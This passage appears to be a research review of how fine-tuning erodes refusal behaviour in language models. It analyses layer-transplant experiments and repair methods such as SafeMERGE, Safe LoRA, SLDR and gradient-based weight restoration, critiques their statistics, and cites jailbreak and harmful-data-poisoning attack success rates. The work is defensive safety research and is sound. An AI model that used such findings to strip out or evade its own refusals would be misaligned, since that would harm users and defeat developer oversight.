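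Restoring a layer may also repair the model even when most of the damage is in another layer. Suppose fine-tuning weakens the refusal signal in layer 5 and makes layer 20 slightly less responsive to it, and the two changes together stop the refusals. Restoring layer 20 lets it respond to the weakened signal, so the model refuses again. This shows that the change in layer 20 was needed to stop the refusals, but not that it was the main cause. The repair may fail on requests where the signal was faint even before fine-tuning.

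Experiments with related methods suggest that these distinctions matter. Labiosa and colleagues compared three sets of layers: those that typing errors disturbed most, those where restoring clean internal states helped most, and those where a small trained repair worked best. The three sets were generally different. Lee and colleagues found that protecting the layers where they could recover refusal did not reliably keep the model from losing it in a new training run, because the damage moved elsewhere.

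## What copying layers between models has shown

Researchers have copied layers between language models for several purposes, but rarely to find out which layers cause alignment loss. The most extensive experiment on refusals copied safety training into models that lacked it. Others measured how varied a model's answers were, or how well it revised text or did mathematics. These experiments still show how such tests work in real models, and they give a reason to doubt the most striking finding so far, that MLP weights matter far more than attention weights.

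### Copying refusals into models without safety training

Zong and colleagues copied different parts of a safety-trained donor model into a recipient model, using two pairs of models. In the Qwen pair, the recipient was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer reasoning model, and the donor was RealSafe-R1-7B, which has the same architecture and had safety training on about 15,000 examples. In the Llama pair, the recipient was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and the donor was saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-tuned Llama. The researchers read all the responses themselves and counted explicit refusals.

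For each of three benchmarks, the experiment used 30 harmful prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered. A score of 0 therefore matches the recipient and a score of 30 matches the donor, so the score divided by 30 is the recovery fraction.

| Weights copied | Qwen, TwinPrompt | Qwen, SGXSTest | Qwen, AdvBench | Llama, TwinPrompt | Llama, SGXSTest | Llama, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
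| All attention parts | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP parts | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. With only 30 prompts, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 46% to 78% for 19 refusals and about 7% to 34% for 5, but they don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. In a larger test of 100 prompts on the Qwen pair, the MLP weights restored 61 refusals and the attention weights restored 8. These 100 prompts, like the 30, had passed the filter for disagreement between the two models, so none of these rates applies to harmful requests in general.

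Aligned attention contributes more than the 8 refusals it adds on its own. The hybrid with aligned MLP weights but unaligned attention weights answered 39 of the 100 prompts that the donor had refused. Most of those 39 refusals probably need aligned attention as well, although some may depend on smaller parameters that weren't copied, or on chance in the sampled responses. Aligned attention therefore adds up to 39 refusals once the aligned MLP weights are in place. Averaging over the two orders of copying gives Shapley values of about 0.235 for attention and 0.765 for the MLP parts. The ratio of MLP to attention is then about three to one, compared with nearly eight to one when each is copied alone.

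The Llama pair may also differ in more than safety training. Zong and colleagues describe the donor as a fine-tuned version of Meta's instruction-trained Llama, but they call the recipient Llama-3.1-8B, which is Meta's name for the pre-trained model. If they used that model, the copied weights carried Meta's instruction training as well as the later safety tuning. A hybrid that is still mostly a pre-trained model may fail to refuse requests because it doesn't behave like an assistant. The Qwen pair is therefore better evidence about safety training.

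### MLP parts have far more weights

Copying all the MLP parts also copies many more weights than copying all the attention parts. Based on the published dimensions of these architectures, each layer of the Qwen model has about 204 million MLP weights and 29 million attention weights, a ratio of seven. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 176 million MLP weights and 42 million attention weights, a ratio of about four. In the Qwen pair, the "MLP" hybrid therefore received 87% of the weights in the layers' matrices, and the "attention" hybrid received 13%.

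Zong and colleagues didn't control for the number of weights copied, but their results allow a rough comparison at equal size because they also copied the MLP parts in blocks of four neighbouring layers. In the Qwen model, one such block has 815 million weights, and all 28 attention parts together have 822 million.

| Weights copied in the Qwen pair | TwinPrompt (of 30) | SGXSTest (of 30) | AdvBench (of 30) | Larger test (of 100) |
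|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention parts | 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Four-layer MLP block, average of seven | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7 to 8 |
| Four-layer MLP block, best of seven | 7 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

At equal size, the attention weights did about as well as an average MLP block, and on AdvBench they did as well as the best one. Results were similar for the Llama pair. All its attention parts together are nearly as large as two MLP blocks, and they restored 5, 0 and 0 refusals on the three benchmarks. The two blocks that the researchers' search chose first restored 4, 1 and 2.

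This comparison isn't perfect either, because the attention weights are spread over the whole model while each block covers only four layers. The number of weights also doesn't measure the amount of change. But the large advantage of the MLP parts seems to come mostly from their size.

Liao and colleagues used a better control in their chart experiment, selecting the same number of weights at random. The random selections recovered 0.555 of the improvement in the model's loss, and the chosen matrices recovered 0.745, only 0.19 more.

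The same control for the Qwen pair would copy a random 87% of the weights in each layer. If that hybrid also refused about 61 of the 100 prompts, there would be little reason to think the MLP weights have a special role.

### The block at layers 8 to 11

Zong and colleagues ran a greedy search to locate refusals more precisely. The search starts with the recipient model and repeatedly adds whichever MLP block restores the most refusals. They ran it on three benchmarks for each pair of models, and all six searches chose layers 8 to 11 first (counting from 0).

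The margins were very small. In four searches, this block beat the next best by one refusal out of 30. In the Qwen pair on SGXSTest, it tied with four other blocks at three refusals, and in the Llama pair on SGXSTest, every block scored zero. The researchers broke ties by counting safe answers that weren't explicit refusals. In the larger test, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 restored 11.

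The six searches don't give six independent results, because the three benchmarks for each pair of models test the same hybrids. If each pair had one best block at a random position, the two pairs would agree by chance about one time in eight.

Copying half of the layers at a time also gives less consistent results. In the Llama pair, nearly all the refusals came from the first half, which fits a source around layers 8 to 11. In the Qwen pair, the second half did at least as well on every benchmark, and in the larger test it restored 44 refusals, compared with 24 for the first half. Qwen's best single block is therefore in the first half, even though that half transfers fewer refusals.

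Layer 8 looked like the most important layer in the block for the Qwen pair. Copying it alone produced 3, 5 and 6 refusals on the three benchmarks, and adding layer 9 reduced these to 2, 3 and 2. The drop might reflect a real interaction between the two layers, because it occurs on every benchmark. But copying layers 8 and 10 together produced 7 refusals on TwinPrompt, as many as the whole block, and none on SGXSTest, so much of this detail may be noise.

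In the larger test, copying all the MLP parts also made the Qwen hybrid refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, while copying only layers 8 to 11 made it refuse one. A developer might prefer the smaller change for this reason, although it restores far fewer of the wanted refusals.

### Do more aligned layers sometimes mean fewer refusals?

In five of the six searches, refusals fell at some point as aligned blocks were added. The largest drop was from 24 to 19, when the last block was added to the Qwen hybrid on TwinPrompt. In the larger test, adding the last block reduced refusals from 64 to 61. Zong and colleagues conclude that blocks interact, and that a well-chosen subset can work better than all the MLP weights together.

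A greedy search can produce such a drop even if the blocks don't interact, because choosing and scoring blocks on the same prompts exaggerates the chosen blocks' scores. At the last step only one candidate is left, so its score isn't exaggerated in this way. Two of the five drops come at this step, as does the drop in the larger test.

The drops are also small enough to be sampling error. If the counts are independent, the drop from 24 to 19 out of 30 has a standard error of about 3.4, and the drop from 64 to 61 out of 100 has a standard error of about 7.

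The evidence is stronger for interaction in the other direction, where blocks copied together produce more refusals than the sum of their separate effects. In the Llama pair on AdvBench, the eight MLP blocks produced one refusal in total when copied separately and 17 when copied together. On TwinPrompt, the eighth block alone raised the count from 12 to 21. In the Qwen pair, by contrast, the blocks' separate effects nearly added up to their combined effect. In the larger test, they produced between 51 and 57 refusals in total when copied separately and 61 when copied together.

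Testing the Llama pair one block at a time would have shown almost no effect, even though copying the MLP weights together transfers most of the refusals on two of the three benchmarks. A restoration test that uses only small sets of layers could miss an effect for the same reason.

### Transferring alignment and repairing its loss

These experiments locate weights that can transfer refusals from one model to another, but they don't locate the damage that later fine-tuning does. The calculation is the same as in a restoration test, but here the two models differ in the weights that safety training changed. In a restoration test, they differ in the weights that fine-tuning on a new task changed, which may be in other layers.

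Suppose that safety training mostly changed the MLP parts of layers 8 to 11, and that fine-tuning on code later stopped the refusals by changing the attention part of layer 15. Copying layers 8 to 11 from the safety-trained model into a model without safety training would make that model refuse, but restoring them in the fine-tuned model would not bring the refusals back, because fine-tuning hardly changed those layers.

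Zong and colleagues suggest that the concentration of refusals in a few blocks could explain why alignment is so easy to lose. This is plausible, but they didn't fine-tune an aligned model to test it. One test would be to fine-tune RealSafe-R1-7B on mathematics until its refusals decline, then restore each MLP block to its original weights. If restoring layers 8 to 11 recovered the most refusals, and clearly more than restoring other blocks with updates of the same size, the transfer result would help predict the damage.

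### Searching every window of layers

In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang and colleagues searched more thoroughly for layers whose pre-trained weights would restore variety to a model's answers, which instruction training tends to make repetitive. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, kept answering Yellowstone when asked to name a national park in the United States. Their method, Selective Layer Restoration, treats every window of neighbouring layers as a candidate, which gives about 500 hybrids for a 32-layer model.

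Generating and judging stories from 500 hybrids would take a lot of computation, so the search used a simpler task to choose between them. Each of 40 prompts asked for a random digit or letter in a given range. The quality score was the probability that the model gave to valid answers. The diversity score was the entropy of those answers, which is highest when all are equally likely. Both scores come from the probabilities for the first token, so the hybrids didn't need to generate any text. The search took between 30 minutes and an hour per model on a single GPU.

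From the windows that kept at least 90% of the instruction-trained model's quality score, they chose the one with the highest diversity. They then tested it on other tasks, including open-ended questions with many correct answers:

| Model | Layers restored (counting from 0) | Correct answers, before and after | Entropy of correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12–17 | 98.6%, 96.8% | 1.44, 2.32 |
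| Qwen2.5-7B | 12–27 | 99.9%, 97.8% | 0.66, 1.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17–27 | 99.4%, 97.8% | 0.77, 1.83 |

In creative writing, diversity rose by an average of 42.5%, while judged quality fell by only 2.1%. Quality fell most in stories and poems. Averaging the two checkpoints across all layers raised diversity less, by 27.3%, and reduced quality more, by 6.0%. The researchers chose the windows on one task and measured the benefit on others, so the gains can't come from choosing and testing on the same prompts.

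The location of the window also mattered. In Llama, restoring the first six layers left the entropy almost unchanged at 1.41. Restoring the last six raised it to 1.77 but reduced correct answers to 90.1%. Gemma showed a similar pattern.

In the Qwen experiment, either the window or the control must have been described incorrectly. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so the chosen window, layers 12 to 27, is the last 16 layers. The control that restored the last 16 layers should therefore have been identical to the chosen hybrid, but it gave 69.5% correct answers instead of 97.8%. A window of 16 out of 28 layers would also be weak evidence that the effect is local.

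The search method would suit a study of alignment loss. A researcher could replace the digits and letters with harmful requests and score each window by the probability of a typical refusal opening. The windows Zhang and colleagues found are weak evidence about alignment, because the study measured diversity and restored weights from before instruction training. Restoring those weights might even weaken refusals, but the study didn't measure that.

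### Breaking a skill is easier than transferring it

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, also copied pre-trained weights into instruction-trained models, and vice versa. They studied how well a model revises a text when told exactly what is wrong, for example that the text is ten words too long. The model had up to eight attempts to meet every requirement. Their controls included a sham copy that changed nothing and a scattered set of layers with the same number of weights.

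Putting pre-trained weights into selected layers did considerable harm across 480 tasks:

| Model | Layers given pre-trained weights | Change in success rate | Change in final length error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0–8 | −6.5 points | +78 words |
| Qwen3-8B | 9–17 | −5.2 points | +16 words |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21–30 | −29.8 points | +81 words |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31–41 | −22.9 points | +119 words |

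The model failed in different ways depending on which group of Gemma layers had pre-trained weights, a difference that a success rate alone would not have shown. With pre-trained weights in layers 21 to 30, the model repeated earlier drafts more often, and its share of edits in the right direction fell by 65.6 points. With pre-trained weights in layers 31 to 41, it repeated itself less but made larger errors.

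Copying instruction-trained layers into the pre-trained models transferred much less. In Gemma, copying layers 21 to 30 raised the share of edits in the right direction from 51% to 75%, but the hybrid succeeded on only 8 of 120 tasks, compared with one for the pre-trained model. The full instruction-trained Gemma succeeded on about a third of the 480 tasks. In Llama, copying layers 8 to 15 and the output layer raised the share of edits in the right direction from 25% to 81%, but the hybrid succeeded on only 10 of 120 tasks. In Qwen, copying either group of layers together with the output layer produced worse edits than the pre-trained model made.

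A layer can therefore seem essential when it is replaced, even if it cannot provide the skill by itself. The skill may need several layers at once, or the replacement layer may not fit with its neighbours. Jiang and colleagues caution that such general disruption limits what their results can show about location.

For alignment loss, a successful restoration test is more convincing than a damaging insertion test, because mismatched layers can easily stop a model from refusing properly but are less likely to make it clearly refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

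### Repairing only the MLP or attention updates

The layer-mask test in *Spectral Unforgetting* is closer to the question of alignment loss because the method it uses, DG-Hard, is meant to repair damage from fine-tuning. DG-Hard filters each matrix's update instead of replacing it with the old weights. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits the update into directions and gives the strength of each. It then keeps the strong directions and removes the weak ones, on the theory that the weak ones are mostly noise from training.

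The test applied this filter to different parts of Qwen3.5-4B after fine-tuning on Winogrande, a test of working out what a word in a sentence refers to. Fine-tuning had reduced the model's score on school mathematics from 93.0% to 57.1% and on science questions from 86.4% to 63.1%. The recovery fractions below follow from those scores:

| Parts filtered | Mathematics | Recovery | Science | Recovery | Share of update kept |
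|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP and attention | 87.7% | 0.85 | 73.9% | 0.46 | 31% |
| MLP only | 89.2% | 0.90 | 72.6% | 0.41 | 63% |
| Attention only | 58.5% | 0.04 | 55.3% | −0.33 | 97% |

All three hybrids kept the new skill, with Winogrande scores between 89% and 90%. The MLP repair recovered almost all the lost mathematics performance, while the attention repair recovered almost none and lowered the science score. But the attention filter left 97% of the update in place, so it barely tested whether the attention updates caused harm. A fair comparison would remove the same amount of change from the MLP and attention layers.

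The test also included Llama-3.2-3B after fine-tuning on medical questions. That model's mathematics score had fallen by only 1.6 points, too small a drop to calculate a useful recovery fraction.

Both fine-tuned models had also lost some of their refusals. In a separate test, DG-Hard filtered the whole model, and the share of harmful requests refused changed as follows:

| Model and fine-tuning task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair | Recovery |
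|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, Winogrande | 96.0% | 81.0% | 94.5% | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 87.5% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 0.59 |

This result does show recovery from alignment loss, but it came from filtering every layer, so it doesn't show which layers caused the loss. The layer-mask test had already produced versions of the same two models with only the MLP updates or only the attention updates filtered. Giving those versions the same harmful requests would have shown how well each repair restored refusals.

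### Which studies restore lost alignment

The studies differ in where the weights come from, which model receives them and what the researchers measured:

| Study | Source of the weights | Recipient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | Safety-trained model | Counterpart without that training | Refusals |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pre-trained model | Instruction-trained model | Variety and quality of answers |
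| Jiang and colleagues | Pre-trained or instruction-trained model | The other of the two | Text revision |
| Liao and colleagues | Pre-trained or fine-tuned CLIP | The other of the two | Chart recognition |
| *Spectral Unforgetting*, layer-mask test | Filtered update added to the aligned checkpoint | None (same model) | Mathematics and other abilities |
| *Spectral Unforgetting*, whole-model repair | Filtered update added to the aligned checkpoint | None (same model) | Refusals, among other abilities |

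None of these studies restores chosen layers from an aligned checkpoint and measures how many refusals return. Only *Spectral Unforgetting* starts with a model that lost refusals through fine-tuning and measures how many return, but it repairs the whole model and doesn't compare layers. Repair methods such as SafeMERGE come closer to the needed test because they change chosen layers after fine-tuning.

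## Repair methods that choose layers by a score

Several methods for repairing a fine-tuned model score each part of it, change the parts the score selects, and measure how much safety returns. The score is in effect a hypothesis about where fine-tuning damaged the model, which the repair roughly tests.

A successful repair doesn't by itself show that the chosen layers caused the loss of alignment. Changing almost any other part of the model might have worked as well, or the method might add new safety training that makes up for damage elsewhere. It is therefore important to check whether repairing the chosen parts works better than repairing random ones of equal number and equal update norm, and whether the method restores the aligned weights or replaces them with safer ones.

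### SafeMERGE and Safe LoRA

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, built on an earlier method called Safe LoRA, which Hsu, Tsai and colleagues introduced in 2024. Both methods assume that the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned base shows which directions in the weights matter for safety. For each weight matrix, this difference is

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}.$$

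In practice the two models are usually an instruction-trained model and its pre-trained base, so $V$ also contains everything else that instruction training changed. The methods then compute

$$C = \frac{V V^{\top}}{\|V\|_F},$$

where $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. Multiplying a fine-tuning update $\Delta$ by $C$ gives more weight to the parts of the update that lie along the strong directions of $V$. The score is the cosine between the update before and after this multiplication:

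$$\rho = \cos(\Delta,\ C\Delta).$$

If $\rho$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the method treats the matrix as damaged. Safe LoRA replaces $\Delta$ with $C\Delta$. SafeMERGE replaces $\Delta$ with the blend $\alpha\Delta + (1-\alpha)\Delta_{\text{safe}}$, where $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$ comes from a separate copy of the aligned checkpoint that has had extra safety training.

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention query and value matrices, so each transformer layer has two scores. They call each adapted matrix a "layer", so Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have 64 layers by their count, and the two Qwen models have 56.

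### What the cosine measures

The Safe LoRA score is computed from the total weight change after training, without gradients, prompts or a safety loss, whereas gradient conflict compares two gradients at one point in training. Adam's steps can differ from the gradient, but this doesn't affect the Safe LoRA score because it uses the actual weight change. However, the score doesn't show whether that change raised the safety loss.

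The score also can't detect when an update opposes the safety direction. The cosine has the same sign as the dot product of $\Delta$ and $C\Delta$, which equals $\|V^{\top}\Delta\|_F^2 / \|V\|_F$ and so is never negative. Replacing $\Delta$ with $-\Delta$ leaves the score unchanged, so an update that undid the safety training would get the same score as one that reinforced it. Djuhera and colleagues say that the method merges matrices whose updates are sufficiently perpendicular or opposed to the safety direction, but opposition doesn't lower this cosine.

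A singular value decomposition of $V$ reveals another problem. Write $\sigma_j$ for the strength of the $j$-th direction of $V$ and $p_j$ for the share of the update's squared norm along that direction. Then

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_j p_j \sigma_j^2}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j \sigma_j^4}}.$$

Suppose $V$ has only two directions, with strengths 10 and 1:

| Share of the update along the strong direction | Score |
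|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the method would repair only the matrix with 10% of its update along the strong direction. It would not repair the matrix with none of its update along that direction, although that update has even less in common with the safety training.

Real updates are spread over thousands of directions, so such extremes are unlikely. But if an update is spread evenly, the score depends only on $V$, and the method may select a matrix because of how instruction training changed it, regardless of what fine-tuning did later. Computing the score for random updates to each matrix would show how much of the ranking comes from $V$ alone.

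Safe LoRA is also in some tension with SPF, which protects refusals by removing the part of the task gradient that lies along alignment directions. Safe LoRA favours that part of the update and suppresses the rest. Both might work because they find their directions differently, but their success can't easily support a single theory of where the damage is.

### How well the merged models behave

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ASRs below are for a set of harmful requests called DirectHarm, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge:

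| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR before fine-tuning | 5.0% | 11.3% | 18.2% | 14.2% |
| ASR after fine-tuning | 27.8% | 28.3% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| ASR with Safe LoRA | 10.2% | 15.1% | 22.3% | 19.4% |
| ASR with SafeMERGE | 7.5% | 8.8% | 8.2% | 10.1% |
| Mathematics after fine-tuning | 27.4% | 78.2% | 70.1% | 77.0% |
| Mathematics with Safe LoRA | 26.2% | 77.9% | 74.4% | 78.1% |
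| Mathematics with SafeMERGE | 27.0% | 78.5% | 72.9% | 78.4% |

SafeMERGE is useful as a defence. It lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in every model, and the models lost almost no mathematical ability. Results were similar after fine-tuning on medical questions.

The recovery fractions are 0.89 for Llama-2, 1.15 for Llama-3.1, 2.41 for Qwen-2 and 1.52 for Qwen-2.5. The last three are above 1, so the repair must have done more than undo damage in those models. The extra safety probably comes from the safety-trained weights. Mixing 2,500 safety examples into the mathematics data, without choosing any layers, also reduced the ASR to 7.5% in Llama-2 and 12.5% in Llama-3.1.

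Safe LoRA adds no safety-trained weights, so it is closer to a restoration test. Its recovery fractions are 0.77, 0.78, 0.42 and 0.34, though the last two, for the Qwen models, are imprecise because those models lost only seven or eight points. Multiplying by $C$ can also shrink the update. For example, if the strongest direction of $V$ has a strength of 0.3, $C\Delta$ is at most 0.3 times as large as $\Delta$. Safe LoRA may work mainly by removing most of the update in the selected matrices, whatever its direction. Shrinking the same updates by the same factor without changing their direction would test this.

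### Did SafeMERGE choose the right matrices?

SafeMERGE merged 28 of the 64 matrices in Llama-2, 29 in Llama-3.1, and 34 of the 56 in each Qwen model. Selecting about half of the matrices gives little information about where alignment was lost. But merging as few as eight matrices substantially reduced harmful answers. The eight chosen by the score may have been especially damaged, or adding safety-trained weights to any eight may have been enough.

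The ablations vary the threshold, the blend proportions and the merging method, but none merges the same number of randomly chosen matrices or matches the update norm. Raising the threshold improved safety and reduced mathematical accuracy, but it also increased the number of merged matrices, so this comparison doesn't test whether the method chose the right ones.

The closest thing to a control is a comparison with Euclidean distance, which measures the size of the change. In Llama-3.1, choosing matrices by distance gave an ASR of 17.4% and a mathematics score of 42.1%, compared with 8.8% and 78.5% for cosine. But Llama-3.1 scored 73.8% on mathematics before any fine-tuning. In the main experiment, the blend kept 80% of the mathematics update in the merged matrices, so a poor choice of matrices should not have lowered the score by more than 30 points. The two runs may have differed in some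 other way, and the comparison doesn't include the number of matrices each score selected.

### Restoring individual weights by gradient

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, restored original values instead of adding new safety training. Their method chooses individual weights and works as follows:

1. Run 256 harmful prompts through both checkpoints and average the internal states for the last token at one layer, the *direction layer*. Yang and colleagues call this average the harmful direction.
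2. Compute the gradient of a loss that falls as the fine-tuned model's average becomes more similar to the aligned model's.
3. Find the weights that a gradient step would move towards their aligned values.
4. From these, take the 0.2% with the largest gradients and copy their aligned values into the fine-tuned model.
5. Repeat the process for up to 20 rounds, with new gradients each time.

The method therefore restores less than 4% of the weights up to the direction layer, and none after it. The direction layer is two-thirds of the way through the model, which is layer 21 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. Yang and colleagues chose this position to balance safety against computing time. They tried positions from one third to five sixths of the depth, and later ones generally worked better, but going beyond two thirds improved safety only slightly and took much longer.

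The selection rule is close to the first-order estimate of harm, which multiplies a weight's gradient by the change in the weight. But the rule uses only the sign of this product and ranks the weights by gradient alone. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 10 and has changed by 0.001, while another has a gradient of 2 and has changed by 0.01. Restoring the second should help twice as much, but the method picks the first.

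Restoring weights can also harm performance on the new task, so the method includes a *rollback* step. If task performance falls by 5% or more during the first five rounds, the method restarts the repair. In each new round, it returns 20% of the restored weights to their fine-tuned values. It chooses the weights that best bring the model's internal states on harmless prompts back to what they were after fine-tuning.

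Yang and colleagues tested the method on 125 fine-tuned models, covering every combination of five starting models, five tasks, and five versions of each task's data. It reduced the average ASR from 33.25% to 1.74%, while task performance fell by an average of 2.9%. Four of the five versions of the data contained harmful examples, so these results mostly concern deliberate or accidental poisoning, not harmless fine-tuning. Only nine models needed the rollback, and it hardly affected their safety, so some of the weights restored in those models were unnecessary.

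### What the restored weights show about location

Each repaired model kept its fine-tuned weights in the last third of its layers, yet it mostly stopped answering harmful requests. The changes in those layers were therefore not enough to maintain the loss of alignment once the method had restored the chosen weights in earlier layers. Apart from SLDR's ablation, this is the most direct evidence from these repair methods about which layers cause the loss.

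The result is still not clear-cut, because some repaired models ended up safer than their aligned checkpoints. In Gemma 2B, the cosine similarity between the average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts was 0.81 in the aligned checkpoint and 0.97 after the repair. Yang and colleagues suggest that this change made the model refuse harmful prompts it had wrongly treated as harmless. It might also have made the model refuse more harmless prompts, which the task scores would probably not show.

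The main comparisons are with other defences, such as RESTA, which adds the same kind of safety change throughout the model. RESTA often reached a similar ASR but reduced performance on several tasks much more. None of these comparisons restores an equal number of random weights or matches the update norm. Restoring the chosen weights would probably work much better than restoring random ones, because restoring a random 4% would leave about 96% of the update in place.

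Even if the method worked better than restoring random weights, that wouldn't show that it had found the main source of the damage. It runs up to 20 rounds of search for changes that improve the model's internal states, and it might find enough of them in many parts of the model. A better test would run the search separately in layers 1 to 7, 8 to 14 and 15 to 21, restoring the same number of weights each time. If all three repairs worked, the method's success would be weak evidence of where the damage came from.

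Neuron-level safety realignment (NLSR), which Xin Yi, Shunfan Zheng and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, first strengthens the safety features of an aligned model to create a reference model, then uses this to identify neurons that matter for safety. It replaces the ones that fine-tuning has changed most with the reference model's versions, without further training. Because the reference model has stronger safety features than the aligned checkpoint, a successful transplant may add safety as well as undo damage. A fair control would transplant randomly chosen neurons from the reference model, matching both the number of neurons and the total change to the weights.

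### SLDR and its test of other layers

*SLDR* chooses layers before fine-tuning begins. The method multiplies all the attention and MLP weights in one layer of the aligned model by $1+\alpha$, then by $1-\alpha$, and counts refusals in each case. The prompts are harmless ones with alarming words, such as "kill time". If the counts are $c^+_\ell$ and $c^-_\ell$, the layer's score is

$$\kappa_\ell = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c^+_\ell(\alpha) - c^-_\ell(\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

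A positive score means that strengthening the layer produces more refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring layers 12 and 13 (counting from 0) had opposite effects, scoring −185 and +200. The formula treats the two signs unequally because it takes the maximum of the values for the two scalings. A layer with values of +300 and +50 scores +300, but a layer with −300 and −50 scores only −50.

After fine-tuning, SLDR trains a LoRA adapter on the layers with the highest and lowest scores, using 100 harmful prompts with safe answers. A router switches the adapter on only when a prompt's internal state is more similar to those of known harmful prompts than to those of harmless ones. For Llama-3.1 fine-tuned on film-review data containing up to 20% harmful examples, SLDR reduced the average attack success rate from 11.54% to 0.08% and barely changed accuracy on the reviews.

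Unlike the other methods, SLDR was also tried on different layers. The test used review data with 10% harmful examples, and gave these ASRs:

| Layers with the recovery adapter | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 49.4% |
| Highest score only | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Lowest score only | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Other layers | 0.9% | 0.2% |

In Mistral, training other layers removed nearly all the harmful answers, so the choice of layers hardly mattered. In Qwen, training the chosen layers worked better, but the difference was probably only two harmful answers versus nine, judging by the scores, which fit a test of about 1,000 prompts. If both repairs were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance in about one test in 15.

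The paper doesn't give the number of other layers in the ablation or match the size of their updates, so the ablation isn't the full control either. The paper still concludes that selecting both layers is essential, which the Mistral results contradict.

*SLDR* also compares its score with three others on Llama-3.1. Its top five layers include two of the top five from Panacea, which perturbs weights to counter harmful training. They include none from Targeted Vaccine, a defence that uses gradients, or Surgery, one that uses attention patterns. Among the top ten, *SLDR* shares four layers with Panacea, four with Targeted Vaccine and two with Surgery. Two random sets of ten layers out of 32 would share about three, so the agreement is close to chance. The four scores measure different things, and their disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong, but they can't all reliably identify the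 same damaged layers.

### Why a successful repair doesn't identify the cause

SLDR shows that a repair can work without identifying the layers that caused the loss of alignment. It calculates its scores on the aligned model, before fine-tuning, so it chooses the same layers whether the model later trains on film reviews, mathematics or code. In one experiment, full fine-tuning updated every layer, and the two-layer adapter still reduced the ASR to 1.1%. The adapter had learned to produce refusals, which it could do whether or not those two layers had caused the model to stop refusing.

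Tests with jailbreaks also suggest that the repair didn't return the model to its earlier state. On jailbreaks written by hand, Llama-3.1 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 12.9% before fine-tuning, 18.2% after it and 15.5% after the repair, so the repair reversed about half of the increase. On ordinary harmful requests, the repair lowered the ASR from 11.4% to zero, below the 1.5% measured before fine-tuning.

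SafeMERGE leaves the same uncertainty because it blends in safety-trained weights. Yang and colleagues avoid this by copying only weights from the aligned model, so their repair shows that the damage depended on some of the changes they removed. It doesn't show that these changes caused more damage than others, since restoring a different set of weights might have repaired the model equally well.

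To test whether these scores identify the layers that cause the loss of alignment, a researcher would have to separate the choice of layers from the repair. In the SafeMERGE models, the researcher could restore the exact aligned weights of the eight matrices with the lowest cosines by setting their fine-tuning updates to zero, then compare the results with those for many random sets of eight, including some with the same combined update norm. The researcher could then do the same with eight matrices chosen by gradient conflict in the same models and see which selection restores more refusals.

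## Copying activations instead of weights

Activation patching leaves a model's weights alone and replaces part of its internal state while it processes a prompt. To compare two checkpoints, a researcher:

1. runs one of them, the donor, on a prompt and saves the residual stream after a chosen layer, at one or more tokens;
2. runs the other, the recipient, on the same prompt and overwrites its state at the same place with the saved one;
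3. lets the recipient's remaining layers finish, and measures the output.

If copying an activation from the aligned checkpoint into the fine-tuned checkpoint makes the latter refuse again, the difference between their activations at that layer was enough to stop the refusals. But that difference could have arisen in that layer or any earlier one.

### What a patched state contains

Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ for what the layer adds to it, so that $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$. (This leaves out what attention brings in from other tokens.) With $A$ for the aligned checkpoint and $F$ for the fine-tuned one, three interventions on the fine-tuned model produce three different states:

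| Intervention at layer $\ell$ | State after layer $\ell$ |
|---|---|
| Patch the whole residual state | $h^A_{\ell-1} + f^A_\ell(h^A_{\ell-1})$ |
| Patch only the layer's own output | $h^F_{\ell-1} + f^A_\ell(h^A_{\ell-1})$ |
| Restore the layer's weights | $h^F_{\ell-1} + f^A_\ell(h^F_{\ell-1})$ |

A residual state patched in from the aligned model includes the contributions of every layer up to that point, whereas a restored layer still receives its input from the fine-tuned model. Suppose fine-tuning changed only layer 5. Patching the whole state after layer 20 brings the refusals back, because that state includes what the aligned layer 5 contributed. Restoring layer 20's weights has no effect, because they never changed. Patching only layer 20's own output might still help, because the aligned model computed that output from input that fine-tuning hadn't altered.

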